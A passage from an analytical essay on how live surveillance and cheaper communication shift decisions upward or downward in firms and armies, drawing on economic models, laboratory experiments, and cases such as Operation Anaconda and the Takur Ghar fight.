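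The opposite signs of the results are more persuasive than their sizes. Firms with planning software are also somewhat more likely to have networks. A hidden trait, such as good management, could explain the results only if it went with more autonomy where there was software and less where there were networks. That is possible, but it is hard to think of such a trait.

The signs of the estimates also count against other explanations. If technology mattered mainly because it helped headquarters watch people, planning software should have reduced plant managers' autonomy. If it mattered mainly by automating routine tasks, design software should have left workers with fewer decisions. And if networks mattered mainly because they helped plants coordinate with each other without going through headquarters, they should have increased local autonomy. Advocates of network-centric warfare expected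 something similar from self-synchronization, but in factories the estimated effect was a decrease. Bloom and colleagues also found no clear difference in the results for multinationals, firms in several industries, or plants away from headquarters, where coordination should matter more.

This evidence compares firms at one time, so it can't rule out that some firms bought networks because they already wanted central control. To address this, Bloom and colleagues looked for instruments, which are outside factors that influence whether a firm has a technology but should not otherwise affect its autonomy.

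For planning software, the researchers used distance from Walldorf, the German town where SAP, the market leader, is based. Firms nearer Walldorf were more likely to have the software. Distance predicted the use of SAP's products but not its competitors', which suggests that it did not just reflect general differences between regions. For networks, they used the price of leased lines in each country, reasoning that a high price matters most in industries that rely heavily on such lines.

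Both estimates kept their signs but became enormous. Planning software now raised plant managers' autonomy by 1.9 standard deviations and networks lowered it by 2.8, roughly ten and fifteen times the original figures. I find it hard to believe

 that a new database or a leased line could change a plant manager's job that much. Both instruments are weak. By the usual measure of strength, the F-statistic, they work out at about 5 and 3, where economists commonly ask for 10, and weak instruments can produce estimates that are far too large. Bloom and colleagues concede that they are "less powerful than we would like". The network estimate is also the less certain of the two, which is unfortunate, because it is the one that bears on whether communication moves decisions up.

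In *Knowledge-based Hierarchies*, Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg reviewed the early tests of the wider theory and judged that these tests had so far confirmed many of its main implications. Garicano was reviewing tests of his own theory, and he also helped run this test.

### Chief executives and their direct reports

As computers spread, chief executives of large American firms also came to have more managers reporting directly to them. The average rose from about 5 to about 10 by the mid-2000s, according to *Who Lives in the C-Suite?* (Guadalupe, Li and Wulf, 2012), which used job descriptions and reporting lines from about 300 firms, starting in 1986. The latest figures come from only 43 firms.

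About three-quarters of the increase consisted of functional managers, such as heads of finance or marketing, who handle one kind of work across the whole company. The rest were general managers, who run a business unit. Guadalupe and colleagues use IBM as an example. Before Louis Gerstner took over in 1993, its business units did their own marketing and ran about 100 campaigns in total. Gerstner appointed a chief marketing officer, who gave the work to a single advertising agency, and this moved marketing decisions from the unit heads to headquarters.

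The details don't fit very well with the idea that computers caused this centralization. Firms that invested more in information technology added administrative chiefs, in areas such as finance, law and personnel, but not more heads of marketing or research. Guadalupe and colleagues suggest that administrative information is easier to combine across businesses, while knowledge about a product is harder to send to headquarters.

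The study had no direct data on who made which decisions, so it used pay as indirect evidence. Division heads' pay fell when heads of marketing or research joined the top team, which suggests that those executives had taken over part of the division heads' work. It did not fall when administrative chiefs joined, so these executives, whose numbers rose with computer spending, seem to have taken the least work from the people below them.

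A wider span of control could mean that a chief executive supervises more of the business personally, or that they leave each direct report alone more. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Flattening Corporation* describes an earlier study by Rajan and Wulf that supported the second interpretation. Lower-level managers were taking on more responsibility, and Wulf thought one reason was that technology had put information "at everyone's fingertips".

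According to Defense One, a Harvard Business School study covering 1986 to 2006 found that chief executives had become more involved in daily business. If this is the study by Guadalupe and colleagues, as the dates suggest, the claim goes beyond the study's evidence. Defense One also says that every improvement in information technology has led to more centralized control, but Bloom and colleagues found otherwise for planning software.

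### Where a live feed fits

A drone feed does not belong wholly with planning software or with data networks. Its effect depends on who receives it.

If only headquarters has the video, the general can learn about the captain's situation more easily, which makes him easier to consult. The feed also shortens each call, because the captain does not have to describe what the general can already see. Both effects move decisions up to headquarters.

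If only the captain has the video, she can see the far bank and has less reason to call headquarters, so decisions move down to her.

In the worked example, subordinates with the fast link refer 25 percent of their problems to the leader. That share rises to 31 percent if the cost of learning halves only for the leader, and falls to about 6 percent if it halves only for the subordinates. If it halves for both, the share falls to just under 8 percent, so in this example giving everyone the same picture leaves more decisions with subordinates. The result could change if the shared picture also made calls much shorter.

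Bloom and colleagues derive the same prediction in a fuller version of their model, where giving managers easier access to information reduces workers' autonomy. In their factory data, however, planning software had no measurable relation to workers' autonomy. The case most like a general with a private video feed therefore has a theoretical argument for it but no support from the firm data.

### From factories to combat

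Networks most clearly affected plant managers' decisions about hiring, investment and products, which can take weeks. A captain's decisions are more like factory decisions about the pace of work and who does what. A leased line in the early 2000s also carried no live video of the shop floor. The study is reasonable evidence that links between sites can move decisions up, but weak evidence about what happens during a firefight.

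Military experience offers some support for the other half of the theory, that making knowledge easier to acquire moves decisions down. In Afghanistan in 2001, one special operations team relied on officers in Saudi Arabia to work out where its targets were, while the other had brought its own air controller and did not have to. Franks also delegated more in 2003, after his air staff had practiced. These are only two cases, and much else had changed by 2003.

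The assumption that the manager can solve every problem that reaches him is much harder to defend in war. The pilots over Iraq could easily call the operations center, but the officers there usually had no answer. A factory engineer who knows the machine can often help from another city, but a colonel may have to make a decision about a river he has never seen.

An enemy can also make communication slow again or cut it off. In the worked example, an army's subordinates trained for the fast link could not solve a quarter of their problems on their own. If jamming then doubled the time each call took, the leader with 30 subordinates would need three times the hours she had. If jamming cut the link, nobody would solve those problems. A firm can usually count on its network, so it risks less by training people to depend on it.

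An army headquarters can add staff officers, much as a firm can hire more managers. The cell that handled urgent targets in 2003 directed far more attacks than one general could have. Extra staff help less when a commander has reserved a decision for himself, as Franks did with the convoy in Kandahar.

The theory also leaves out the interventions that Singer's officers complained about most. In Garicano's hierarchy, superiors step in only when subordinates ask for help. The captain in Iraq had not asked the brigadier general where to put his soldiers, and presumably knew already. Cheaper communication made the brigadier's call possible, but the model doesn't explain why the brigadier would make it.

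## Why leaders who can watch intervene, and how subordinates respond

Singer's interviews suggest several motives for uninvited interventions like the brigadier general's. The evidence for these motives is uneven, and some of the best comes from laboratory experiments in which participants' careers were not at risk.

### Answering for what one could have stopped

The four-star general who chose the size of a bomb told Singer that he would have to answer for any civilian deaths, so he thought he should use the technology if it let him make sure the strike went as he wanted. Task & Purpose's *We Preach Subordinate Empowerment, So Why Don’t We Practice It?*, a commentary on the U.S. Army, describes similar pressure across the service. Mistakes that once went unnoticed can now have strategic consequences, and senior officers have taken decisions away from junior ones for the sake of safety. The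 commentary claims that battalion commanders often approve missions they could have approved as lieutenants 20 years earlier, but offers no figures.

Commanders were responsible for their subordinates' mistakes long before they had video, but a general who learned of a bad strike the next morning could truthfully say he had no chance to stop it. If he watched it live, he may have to explain to an investigator what was on his screen, when it appeared and why he said nothing.

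Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, an economic theory of who really controls decisions, report that some courts and legal scholars reason similarly about companies. On this view, directors and parent companies should bear more liability when they oversee fewer activities, because they have more control over each one. By the same logic, a general who watched one compound for two hours has less excuse than one who was responsible for a hundred compounds.

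Accountability could also discourage a leader from intervening. A general who picks the bomb himself can't blame a captain for the choice, so a cautious general might prefer to leave the room. But he also has a reason to intervene, because people tend to approve of close supervision. Buell (1997) describes an experiment by Jeffrey Pfeffer, Robert Cialdini and two doctoral students in which 282 MBA students took part in designing a wristwatch advertisement. Outside observers rated the final advertisement more highly if they believed a supervisor had been more involved in making it. If investigators judge military operations in the same way, a general whose operation fails may look diligent if he intervened and negligent if he stayed silent. However, an experiment on advertising is weak evidence of how investigators judge military operations.

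An experiment on delegation provides better evidence that knowing more makes it harder to let someone else decide. In *The Lure of Authority*, Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013) had pairs of participants choose among projects whose values they could discover only through effort. The leader could keep the right to choose or give it to the subordinate. Leaders gave it away only about 40 percent of the time when doing so would have raised their expected earnings. They had reasonable expectations of how hard their subordinates would work, so distrust doesn't explain their reluctance.

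In the experiment by Fehr and colleagues, some leaders delegated, found out which project was best for them and then saw the subordinate choose another. They were less likely to delegate in the next round than leaders who had delegated and found out nothing, even when both had earned the same amount. Leaders also delegated more often when they could never learn what the projects were worth, although delegation was less profitable in that version of the game than in the comparison version. Fehr and colleagues think people dislike being overruled and want to avoid regretting their choices. A live feed gives a general many more chances to feel that regret.

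### Confidence and old habits

A general may also believe that he understands the mission better than the captain. Singer grants that this is sensible up to a point, since the commander wrote the statement of intent and subordinates have lost battles by misreading it. But a commander can know the purpose of an operation without knowing which side of a wall a squad should be on.

The wristwatch experiment suggests that leaders also overrate their own contribution. All the students actually played managers, and the more control they felt they had, the more highly they rated the advertisement, their own ability and their supposed subordinates. A general who intervenes successfully may therefore think better of both his own judgment and his captain, and see no reason to stop.

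Singer calls another motive the "Super Bowl" effect. Generals have spent their careers preparing for battle and often remember their years in the field as the best part, so they do not want to miss the fighting because they were promoted. Singer cites their particular attraction to combat decisions, but accountability would produce the same pattern, because mistakes in combat can kill people. Task & Purpose also reports that leaders use drones to check for uniform infractions, which a desire to take part in battle would not explain. The effect may well be real for some officers, but Singer doesn't test it against other explanations.

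Each of these motives affects some leaders more than others. A scholar at the Army War College told Breaking Defense (2017) about four-star generals who watched a platoon on Predator video and asked for its radio frequency. The scholar had also worked with a commander who set limits and told subordinates to work out the rest, and thought the difference was "largely personality-driven". Breaking Defense adds that officers who have suffered for a subordinate's mistake can become very controlling.

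Live video may trigger these motives when it shows a subordinate departing from what a commander expected. According to a U.S. Army summary of his 2025 thesis, Major Salvatore Corrado argues that even slight departures make senior commanders feel compelled to intervene. Mission command depends on subordinates making such departures, but a captain who turns away from the ford she was ordered to use can appear to be making a mistake, especially if the feed shows the turn but not her scouts' report about the bridge.

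### Why a subordinate might stop looking

In Aghion and Tirole's model, the prospect of intervention can change a subordinate's behavior before anyone intervenes. A leader and a subordinate choose among at least three courses of action that look alike at first. Some are so bad that a person unable to tell them apart would rather do nothing than pick one.

The leader and the subordinate both investigate. The leader has probability E of learning what every option is worth, and the subordinate has probability e. If the leader learns this, she chooses the option she likes best. Otherwise, she approves the subordinate's recommendation, because she has no better information. She always keeps formal authority, but he has real authority whenever he knows what the options are worth and she doesn't.

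Getting his preferred option is worth b to the subordinate. His investigation makes a difference only if the leader hasn't found the answer herself, which has a probability of 1 − E. He therefore keeps adding effort until the expected benefit of a little more equals its cost:

(1 − E) × b = marginal cost of effort

If b is 0.8 and effort e reduces his payoff by e²/2, the marginal reduction is e, so his best choice is e = 0.8 × (1 − E). The chance that at least one of them knows the answer is 1 − (1 − E)(1 − e).

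| Chance the leader knows (E) | Chance the subordinate knows (e) | Chance that anyone knows |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| 0.4 | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| 0.6 | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.91 |

If better surveillance raises E, the leader's chance of knowing the answer, from 0.1 to 0.6, the subordinate's chance falls from 0.72 to 0.32. The chance that at least one of them knows falls slightly, from about 0.75 to 0.73. The leader would have to know the answer more than three-quarters of the time for the two together to do better than an unwatched subordinate alone.

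Who holds the knowledge matters more than the small fall in the last column. If the leader's screen failed after the subordinate had adjusted to it, the chance that anyone knew would be only 0.32.

The subordinate in this model would put in less effort even if he felt no resentment and wanted exactly what the leader wanted, because whatever he learns is useless when the leader already knows it. At the river, the captain has less reason to send scouts south if she expects division to find the bridge on video and tell her to use it.

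The leader's behavior can make the problem worse. In Aghion and Tirole's full model, she chooses how much to investigate, and she investigates more when the stakes are high or when she expects little from her subordinate. When surveillance becomes easier, she investigates more and he responds by investigating less, which gives her a further reason to investigate. Aghion and Tirole assume that this process settles at a single stable point.

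In Aghion and Tirole's model, overload protects subordinates' initiative because a leader with many subordinates can't investigate all their problems. The best organization always gives its leader somewhat more people than she can comfortably supervise, because they then believe she will leave them alone. A promise to stay away would not work as well, since she could always come back. Distance once gave a general's subordinates similar protection from interference.

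### What the result depends on

The example treats the leader's knowledge and the subordinate's as equally useful, which favors delegation. A leader usually gains something by choosing for herself. With the numbers above, and ignoring the resources that watching takes, she is better off with E at 0.6 than at 0.1 unless the subordinate's favorite option gives her more than 96 percent of the benefit she would get from her own. An army writes a commander's intent partly to bring the actual share close to 100 percent. Whether it succeeds may matter more than the exact amount of surveillance.

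The chance that anyone knows falls only if the subordinate is also keen, with b above 0.5. If b is 0.5 or less, that chance rises steadily as the leader learns more. Units with the most initiative therefore have the most to lose when a general is watching, while poorly motivated ones might improve.

Aghion and Tirole make several other simplifying assumptions. Each person learns everything or nothing, and the subordinate does not respond to bonuses. In the main version, the leader and subordinate investigate at the same time, although they say the results are essentially the same if she waits for his report. They also assume that whatever the leader learns is true. But a general watching a drone feed may be confident and wrong. The subordinate has then lost his incentive to investigate, and the leader hasn't gained the knowledge to make up for it.

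The result reverses when both sides know in advance what counts as bad behavior. Aghion and Tirole's examples include cheating on taxes and embezzling from an employer. Checking the accounts more often gives an embezzler a stronger reason to stop and does not discourage him from discovering anything useful. The military equivalents might be sleeping on guard duty or mistreating prisoners. Close observation can reduce both, even if it discourages a captain from looking for another crossing.

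Fehr and colleagues based their experiment on this model, and the results supported its main predictions about how behavior changes. But many subordinates put in even less effort than predicted. Between 30 and 50 percent put in none, although a little effort cost little and was almost always worthwhile. Leaders put in more effort than predicted. The demotivating effect was concentrated in a minority of subordinates, so an average might hide units that had more or less given up. The wider evidence is thin, and Herz and Zihlmann (2023) describe the empirical understanding of how hierarchies affect motivation as "still relatively poor".

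### Asking first

Officers complain to Singer of a "Mother, may I?" syndrome, in which generals want to inspect a situation for themselves before anyone acts. Subordinates can also get into the habit of waiting for approval without being ordered to. Pilots over Kosovo were overcautious, for example, though they may have been reacting to the bombing error near Djakovica as much as to their loss of authority.

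The model explains this by a subordinate's choice of whether to pass on information that could help the leader investigate. Suppose the leader's favorite option is worth half as much to him as his own. He then gains from informing her only if his chance of finding the answer himself is below one-half. If that chance is 0.72, he would rather keep quiet and work on the problem, but if it is 0.32, he would rather she took it over. Close supervision can therefore lead a subordinate who would have worked independently to pass his information to headquarters.

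Others avoid their superiors. According to Task & Purpose, many company commanders in World War II went on patrol with their platoons just to escape the constant demands on the radio.

### Learning to decide

A former Predator squadron commander told Singer that the first intervention might save the day, but he worried more that the lieutenant would learn from it that the people in the rear were smarter. That lieutenant could become a general with the authority to make decisions but no experience making them.

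Live surveillance could plausibly deprive junior officers of practice in making decisions, but the best-known evidence of such lost practice concerns a different kind of interference. In *Stifled Innovation?* (April 2002), Leonard Wong of the Army War College found that company commanders seldom had the chance to make decisions, or to fail, learn and try again. He blamed mandatory training events, prescribed procedures and disruptions from higher headquarters. The study appeared only months after the first armed Predator strike, so live drone video can't have caused much of what he described.

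Measuring the effect of live video would require following officers for years and comparing those whose superiors often intervened with those whose superiors left them alone. Neither Wong nor Singer had such a comparison.

### Experiments on being watched

Experiments on monitoring have produced mixed results. *When an AI Judges Your Work* (Almog, Lippman and Martin, 2026) describes an experiment by Dickinson and Villeval in which monitoring reduced effort once it passed a certain threshold. It also cites a field experiment in call centers, where some workers behaved like "rational cheaters" who responded strategically to how closely their employer checked on them. These results can both be true, since monitoring may reduce both cheating and effort.

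In their own experiment, 208 online workers wrote captions for 20 images. About half were told that a graduate student would judge the captions, and the rest that ChatGPT would. Workers with the AI judge wrote longer captions, averaging 251 characters against 229, but spent less time on each one. For a given length, their captions were also worse, by 12 to 21 percent of a standard deviation. These workers were nearly twice as likely to use outside tools. Every worker had a judge, so the experiment shows the effect of replacing a human judge with an AI, not the effect of introducing monitoring.

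Professional tennis allows a comparison of decisions with and without review. From 2006, players could challenge line calls and have the Hawk-Eye camera system settle them in front of the crowd. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) compares officials' original calls in 109 matches without these challenges and 589 with them. For balls landing up to 20 millimeters outside the line, the rate of mistaken "in" calls was 8.6 percentage points higher in matches with challenges. For balls just inside the line, the rate of mistaken "out" calls was 4.1 points lower. A mistaken "out" call stops the rally, so an umpire who reverses it must decide whether to replay or award the point, which can start another argument.

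The officials' overall accuracy did not get worse, but they seem to have shifted toward the mistake that was easier to correct. Tournaments did not adopt the system at random, so other differences between them could account for part of this shift. A captain who expects a review might similarly choose a delay she can explain over a crossing that might fail.

Major League Baseball introduced a similar challenge system for balls and strikes in 2026. *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 4 million calls from 2015 to 2026 and found that umpires moved closer to the machine's strike zone. After a player successfully challenged a call, the umpire briefly adjusted similar calls, but the change did not consistently last into the next game. The league also changed its definition of the zone in 2026, so the study can't separate the effect of review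 from the effect of the new definition.

Both sports are more like the embezzlement case than the river case, because everyone knows before the ball lands what would make a call wrong, and an official has no new options to discover. These results show that review changes people's choices, but they can't show whether it suppresses initiative.

Research on AI managers has a related weakness. *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025) calls earlier experiments contradictory and points out that many lacked real-time monitoring or gave workers too little discretion. Experiments that gave workers so little discretion could not have detected much loss of initiative. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes an online field experiment that found no significant difference in performance or motivation between people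 with AI and human managers, but says that the broader research on management by algorithm documents lost autonomy and more intense work. *Algorithmic Management and the Future of Human Work* (2025) also reports lost autonomy but notes that some workers like the apparent objectivity of algorithms.

### The case for watching

Defenders of live feeds argue that observation can make delegation safer. A colonel who has watched a captain handle several difficult situations has better reason to trust her with the next one than a colonel who has only read her reports. According to the U.S. Army summary of another 2025 thesis, Lieutenant Colonel Brough McDonald argues for a common picture much as the network-centric theorists did.

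Watching also lets leaders correct mistakes early and spread good methods. INSS, a research institute at the U.S. National Defense University, argues that an exaggerated fear of micromanagement made senior officers reluctant to impose successful tactics on brigade commanders in Iraq and Afghanistan. Major General Doug Crissman, who ran the Army's Mission Command Center, similarly told C4ISRNET that "mission command is not the opposite of micromanagement."

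Aghion and Tirole's model gives this reply some support. Suppose the leader still knows the answer 60 percent of the time but has given the subordinate the right to decide, so she can advise him when he is stuck but can't overrule him. If her favorite option is again worth half as much to him as his own, his chance of finding the answer rises from 0.32 to 0.56. The chance that at least one of them knows it rises from 0.73 to 0.82, above the 0.75 they achieved when she could hardly see anything.

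In the model, most of the damage comes from the leader's power to overrule the subordinate, though her advice also reduces his effort a little. She can't easily convince him that she won't use that power, because in a single encounter an informed leader would always overrule him. Aghion and Tirole think a patient leader can build a reputation for overruling people only in important matters. A general has time to earn that reputation if he commands the same captains for a year, but not if he joins a video feed for a single night. If he says nothing that night, he still has to explain why afterward.

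## What distant leaders misread, and how decisions pile up

A general can misread a live feed, and even when he reads it correctly, he can deal with only a limited number of problems in an hour. American headquarters had trouble with both during Operation Anaconda in eastern Afghanistan in March 2002.

### A valley full of sensors

Anaconda was an attempt to trap Taliban and al-Qaeda fighters in the Shah-i-Kot valley. Afghan militia with American advisers were to push in from the west, while American infantry landed by helicopter in the east to block the way out to Pakistan. Planners expected 150 to 200 fighters, most of whom would try to escape, and thought the operation would take about three days. It took about two weeks. *Was Operation Anaconda ill-fated from start?* (Grossman, 2004) puts the enemy's real strength at ten times the estimate, while *Criticisms Associated With Operation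 Anaconda* (Marzano, 2006), a Naval War College student paper, puts it at nearly five times. According to *The Coils of the Anaconda*, eight Americans and six of their Afghan allies died, and 86 Americans and 53 Afghans were wounded.

*Pentagon Gadget Fetish Questioned* (2003) summarizes a study by Stephen Biddle of the Army War College, who found that drones and other advanced sensors worked only sporadically in Afghanistan, even though the Americans had turned every available surveillance system on a small area before the worst of the fighting.

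The misreadings began on the first night. The crew of an AC-130, a gunship with sensors that work in the dark, took part of the Afghan column for the enemy and opened fire, killing an American adviser and two Afghans. (Marzano mentions the attack but still claims that the operation had no friendly-fire incidents.)

Intelligence officers had estimated that the valley held about 1,400 civilians. Colonel Francis Wiercinski, who commanded the American infantry brigade, realized that the estimate was wrong as his helicopter came in. He saw "no colors, no smoke, no animals, no hanging clothes" in the villages below, and concluded that only fighters were left.

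Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use but cannot easily write down or transmit. Wiercinski could have reported the missing laundry in one sentence. He noticed it was missing because he had a sense of how an inhabited village should look, and that sense would have been much harder to put into a message. An analyst who shared it might have noticed the missing laundry on video, but one who lacked it could have watched the villages for days without seeing anything wrong.

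### The fight on Takur Ghar

The worst losses came on Takur Ghar, a 10,000-foot mountain above the southern end of the valley. *Pitfalls of Technology* (Milani, 2003) reconstructs the fight. Milani, the Army officer who compiled the classified report on it, interviewed most of the participants, studied the video and climbed the mountain three weeks later. Biddle advised him on the paper, so the two men's doubts about sensors are not independent.

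A reconnaissance team of six Navy SEALs and an Air Force controller planned to land below the peak and climb for about four hours in the dark. An air strike and an engine fault delayed them until too little of the night remained for the climb. The team leader asked for another day. His parent headquarters neither agreed nor refused, but reminded him how much the operation needed the observation post. He and the helicopter crew therefore decided to land on the summit, which broke a basic rule of reconnaissance. They thought it was safe because they had seen nothing suspicious in photographs of the peak, and an AC-130 crew had scanned it and reported it secure.

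Al-Qaeda fighters had dug bunkers under the trees and hung a tent in a crevice, where it looked like a shadow from above. Snow covered everything else, including a heavy machine gun. When the helicopter touched down at about 3 a.m. on March 4, the men aboard saw fresh tracks and goatskins. A rocket-propelled grenade hit the helicopter almost at once. Petty Officer Neil Roberts fell off the ramp as the pilot took off, and the damaged helicopter came down seven kilometers away.

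The officer in charge of the reconnaissance teams was in a vehicle within sight of the mountain. He knew the area well and could talk to the aircraft and teams nearby, but he had no video. The commander of the special operations task force moved control of the rescue from him to a staff on an island off Oman, more than a thousand miles away, mainly because that staff could watch a Predator feed. But no Predator was over the summit until almost an hour and a half after Roberts fell.

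The staff in Oman had to give orders by satellite radio, which was unreliable and already crowded. Just before 5 a.m. the SEALs went back for Roberts. Enemy fighters wounded two men and drove the team off the summit. The team left behind its controller, Technical Sergeant John Chapman, whom the team leader believed dead. Two helicopters carrying Rangers were on their way. The staff told them to land away from the summit, but the message went through several relays, and the lead crew either never received it or misunderstood it. The crew flew to the spot where fighters had already hit two helicopters. The fighters shot this one down at about 6:15, and four of the men aboard died during the landing or soon after. The staff in Oman watched on video. In all, seven Americans died on the mountain.

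Milani argues that the officer in the vehicle would have insisted on a different landing zone for the Rangers and could have told the pilots himself over a more reliable radio. The task force commander later conceded that leaving him in control would probably have been better.

This argument is persuasive about the Rangers' landing zone but less so about Roberts. The officer in the vehicle had already wanted an AC-130 to fire on parts of the summit so that Roberts could break away, but the crew had held back because they could not tell whether other Americans were with him. The officer also did not know about the new landing site, because the team leader had radioed a different headquarters about the delay.

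The survivors beside the crashed helicopter best understood what had happened. They had one satellite radio, and so many headquarters in the rear were on the channel asking for information that the survivors could not get their account through.

### What viewers thought they saw

The Predator over Takur Ghar filmed differences in heat from more than a mile above the summit. Milani compares the sharpness of the video to 20/200 vision, which counts as legal blindness in the United States.

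Major General Franklin Hagenbeck, who commanded Anaconda, suggested that he had watched three men capture Roberts and execute him. Other viewers of the same feed saw Roberts take several wounds and attack a bunker with his pistol. After studying the recordings repeatedly, most viewers settled on the second version. The deputy commanding officer told that version to more than a thousand people at Roberts's memorial service, and the belief lasted almost a month.

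The inquiry contradicted both versions. At 4:27 a.m. the video showed someone falling at the exact place where the Rangers later found Roberts. The body there cooled from then on, while the man attacking the bunker lived until about 6:07. Roberts's pistol was still as he had packed it for the mission. The attacker was an enemy fighter wearing trousers from Roberts's rucksack. Nobody could have made out the trousers on a thermal image, so they don't explain the mistake. Milani attributes it to how badly Roberts's colleagues wanted to see him alive and fighting.

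In 2003 Milani could not say whether the person shooting at the attacker from inside the bunker was a confused al-Qaeda fighter or Chapman. He returned to the question in a 2015 addendum, after Air Force analysts had compared how quickly bodies cooled on the recording. Chapman's body had stayed warm for more than 80 minutes, far longer than that of a fighter who died nearby, and Milani now judged that Chapman had probably survived and fought on alone. If so, people at two headquarters watched Chapman's last fight and thought his attacker was the American.

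Singer tells a vaguer story, in which commanders watched al-Qaeda fighters cross a mountain and took them for Americans because their plans had put Americans there. Officers did make a similar mistake, but from a radio report. An AC-130 crew reported an infrared strobe light on the summit with eight to ten people around it. The light was almost certainly Roberts's, and the people were closing in on him. Officers up the chain of command guessed that the group was another American team, which had a meeting planned elsewhere in the valley that night. Singer's version may combine this mistake with the one about the video.

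### Calls from other headquarters

Predators sent video of Anaconda to bases and offices around the world, and Hagenbeck told an interviewer how disruptive this was. In Singer's account, officers from Tampa to the Pentagon felt able to join in, and called Hagenbeck's staff with questions and suggestions. Some only wanted details for their own generals' morning briefings. The headquarters taking these calls had 167 people, far fewer than a task force of that kind normally has. Major Louis Bello, who coordinated the division's fire support, thought the video also drew commanders' attention to whatever the drone was filming, when more important things were often happening elsewhere.

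Meanwhile, decisions that did belong to General Franks had to wait for him. Marzano, drawing largely on Sean Naylor's book about the battle, says that Franks's headquarters in Florida held three video conferences a day. Between conferences, commanders found him very hard to reach because he and his staff spent hours preparing for the defense secretary's press briefings. If the conferences were evenly spaced, a new problem would have waited an average of four hours for the next one.

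When a general takes over more decisions than he can handle, his staff may end up making them. Grossman summarizes a thesis by Major Mark Davis, an Army special operations officer, who found that 25 organizations reported to the land commander in Kuwait, about five times as many as the old rule of thumb advised. The commander could not keep up, so his staff directed units in his place. Davis found the same at Franks's headquarters. In these cases, staff officers exercised the authority that had formally moved up to a general, though they had neither his experience nor a captain's view of the ground.

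It is debatable how much any of this affected the battle. Hagenbeck told Grossman that command problems had little effect on the outcome, though he had been one of the commanders. Other officers blamed poor planning and poor communication between leaders. Marzano thinks a general can run a war from Florida if he stays reachable and works the same hours as the people fighting it, and he attributes most of the trouble to a badly designed chain of command. The intelligence was also bad, and would have been just as bad if Franks had been near the battlefield.

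### Idle on the map

On the evening of March 4, headquarters radioed Lieutenant Colonel Paul LaCamera, whose battalion had just landed in the valley, and told him to climb Takur Ghar and clear it. LaCamera agreed but said that "somebody back there is not seeing the same map I am". His men got about a quarter of the way up before stopping for the night. The next day headquarters sent them to secure a crashed helicopter instead, but there was no helicopter.

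In Singer's example from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Franks was looking at Blue Force Tracker, which plots American units on a common operational picture. It showed several units of the Army's V Corps with no Iraqi units near them. He concluded that they were neither moving nor fighting, and he berated his land commander. In fact they were in one of the hardest fights of the invasion, against small teams of Saddam Fedayeen, an Iraqi paramilitary force.

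Singer says that Franks's headquarters was looking at the battle on the wrong scale, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the Fedayeen teams were too small to have their own icons. Franks could have zoomed in until he saw each American company separately and still have found no enemy marked beside it. A blank area on such a map can mean that no enemy is there or that nobody has plotted one.

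The story is secondhand. Singer twice says "reportedly", gives no date and does not name the units. *On Point* (Fontenot, Degen and Tohn, 2004), the Army's history of the invasion, describes heavy fighting against paramilitaries around Samawah and Najaf in the first week. V Corps was certainly busy, so the mistake is plausible, but the book doesn't confirm what Franks saw or what he said about it.

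### How decisions queue

A leader who reads every picture correctly can still be too slow. Singer quotes an Air Force officer who had information that could have saved lives, and who said it "sat in someone's e-mail queue for six hours". The simplest mathematical model of a queue has one person dealing with problems one at a time. The average time from asking for a decision to getting it is:

1 / (capacity − arrivals)

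Capacity is the number of problems the leader can settle in an hour, arrivals are the number that reach him in an hour, and the answer is in hours. Suppose he can settle six an hour, or one every ten minutes on average. The table compares him with ten subordinates who each work half as fast and share the same problems equally.

| Problems per hour | One leader | Ten subordinates |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 minutes | 22 minutes |
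| 5 | 60 minutes | 24 minutes |
| 5.7 | 200 minutes | 25 minutes |

At three problems an hour, the leader is slightly faster than his subordinates, and he stays faster up to about 3.3. Beyond that, his delays grow very quickly. Going from 5 problems an hour to 5.7 adds 14 percent to his work but more than triples the time people wait. At 5.7, people wait an average of 200 minutes for a decision, though he spends only ten minutes on each problem. He handles problems as fast as they arrive, but an average of 19 are on his desk. In the earlier example of a faster radio link, one leader's load rose from 75 to 150 percent of her time. Her backlog would keep growing and never settle around an average.

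The formula assumes that problems arrive at random and independently of each other, and that the time each one takes also varies at random, with many short ones and a few long ones. It also assumes that the leader takes them in order and never rests, and that nobody gives up waiting. If every decision took exactly ten minutes instead of varying, the 200 minutes would fall to 105.

The formula also describes a long-run average. A leader who started with no backlog and received 5.7 problems an hour would need many days to reach that average, so delays in a single night would be shorter. A crisis is more likely to bring in problems faster than anyone can settle them. If eight arrived every hour, his backlog would grow by about two an hour. After six hours he would have about twelve problems waiting, and a new one would wait about two hours.

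Taking urgent problems first helps with those, but it makes the rest wait longer. It also encourages people to call everything urgent. Singer describes the same thing happening down the chain of command, with generals around the world all marking their orders to units as priorities.

The comparison favors subordinates partly because the ten of them together have five times the leader's capacity. It doesn't measure the quality of their decisions, and it treats the problems as separate. If two companies want to use the same bridge, their captains must agree between themselves or refer the decision to someone above them both.

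### Why people keep asking

Some people would stop referring problems to a leader who had become slow, but usually too late. The captain at the river may think it worth waiting an hour for permission to use the farm bridge, because she then no longer carries the risk alone. If the bridge collapses, the colonel who approved its use will have to explain why.

The price to others does not enter into her choice, because she does not pay it and probably cannot see how many people are waiting. In the same model, the extra delay that one more referral imposes on everyone else adds up to:

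arrivals / (capacity − arrivals)²

With three problems an hour, the captain's question delays her by 20 minutes and everyone else by a combined 20 minutes. With five an hour, it delays her by one hour and the others by a combined five hours. With 5.7 an hour, the delays are a little over three hours for her and about 63 hours for the others combined. She could be sensible about her own risk at each step while the whole force came to a halt.

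*The Regulation of Queue Size by Levying Tolls* (1969), by the Israeli operations researcher Pinhas Naor, showed that people who consider only their own interests will join a queue that is already too long for the good of the group. Naor proposed charging people to join. An army can't reasonably charge a captain for asking questions, but it could tell her how long the queue is, or let her proceed if no answer comes within a set time.

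### The strike in Uruzgan

On February 21, 2010, American helicopters destroyed three vehicles in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, and killed as many as 23 civilians. A Predator crew in Nevada had followed the vehicles for more than three hours. A special forces team was searching a village in the area, and its commander, a captain, believed the people in the vehicles were coming to attack him. The captain, rather than a distant general, approved the strike.

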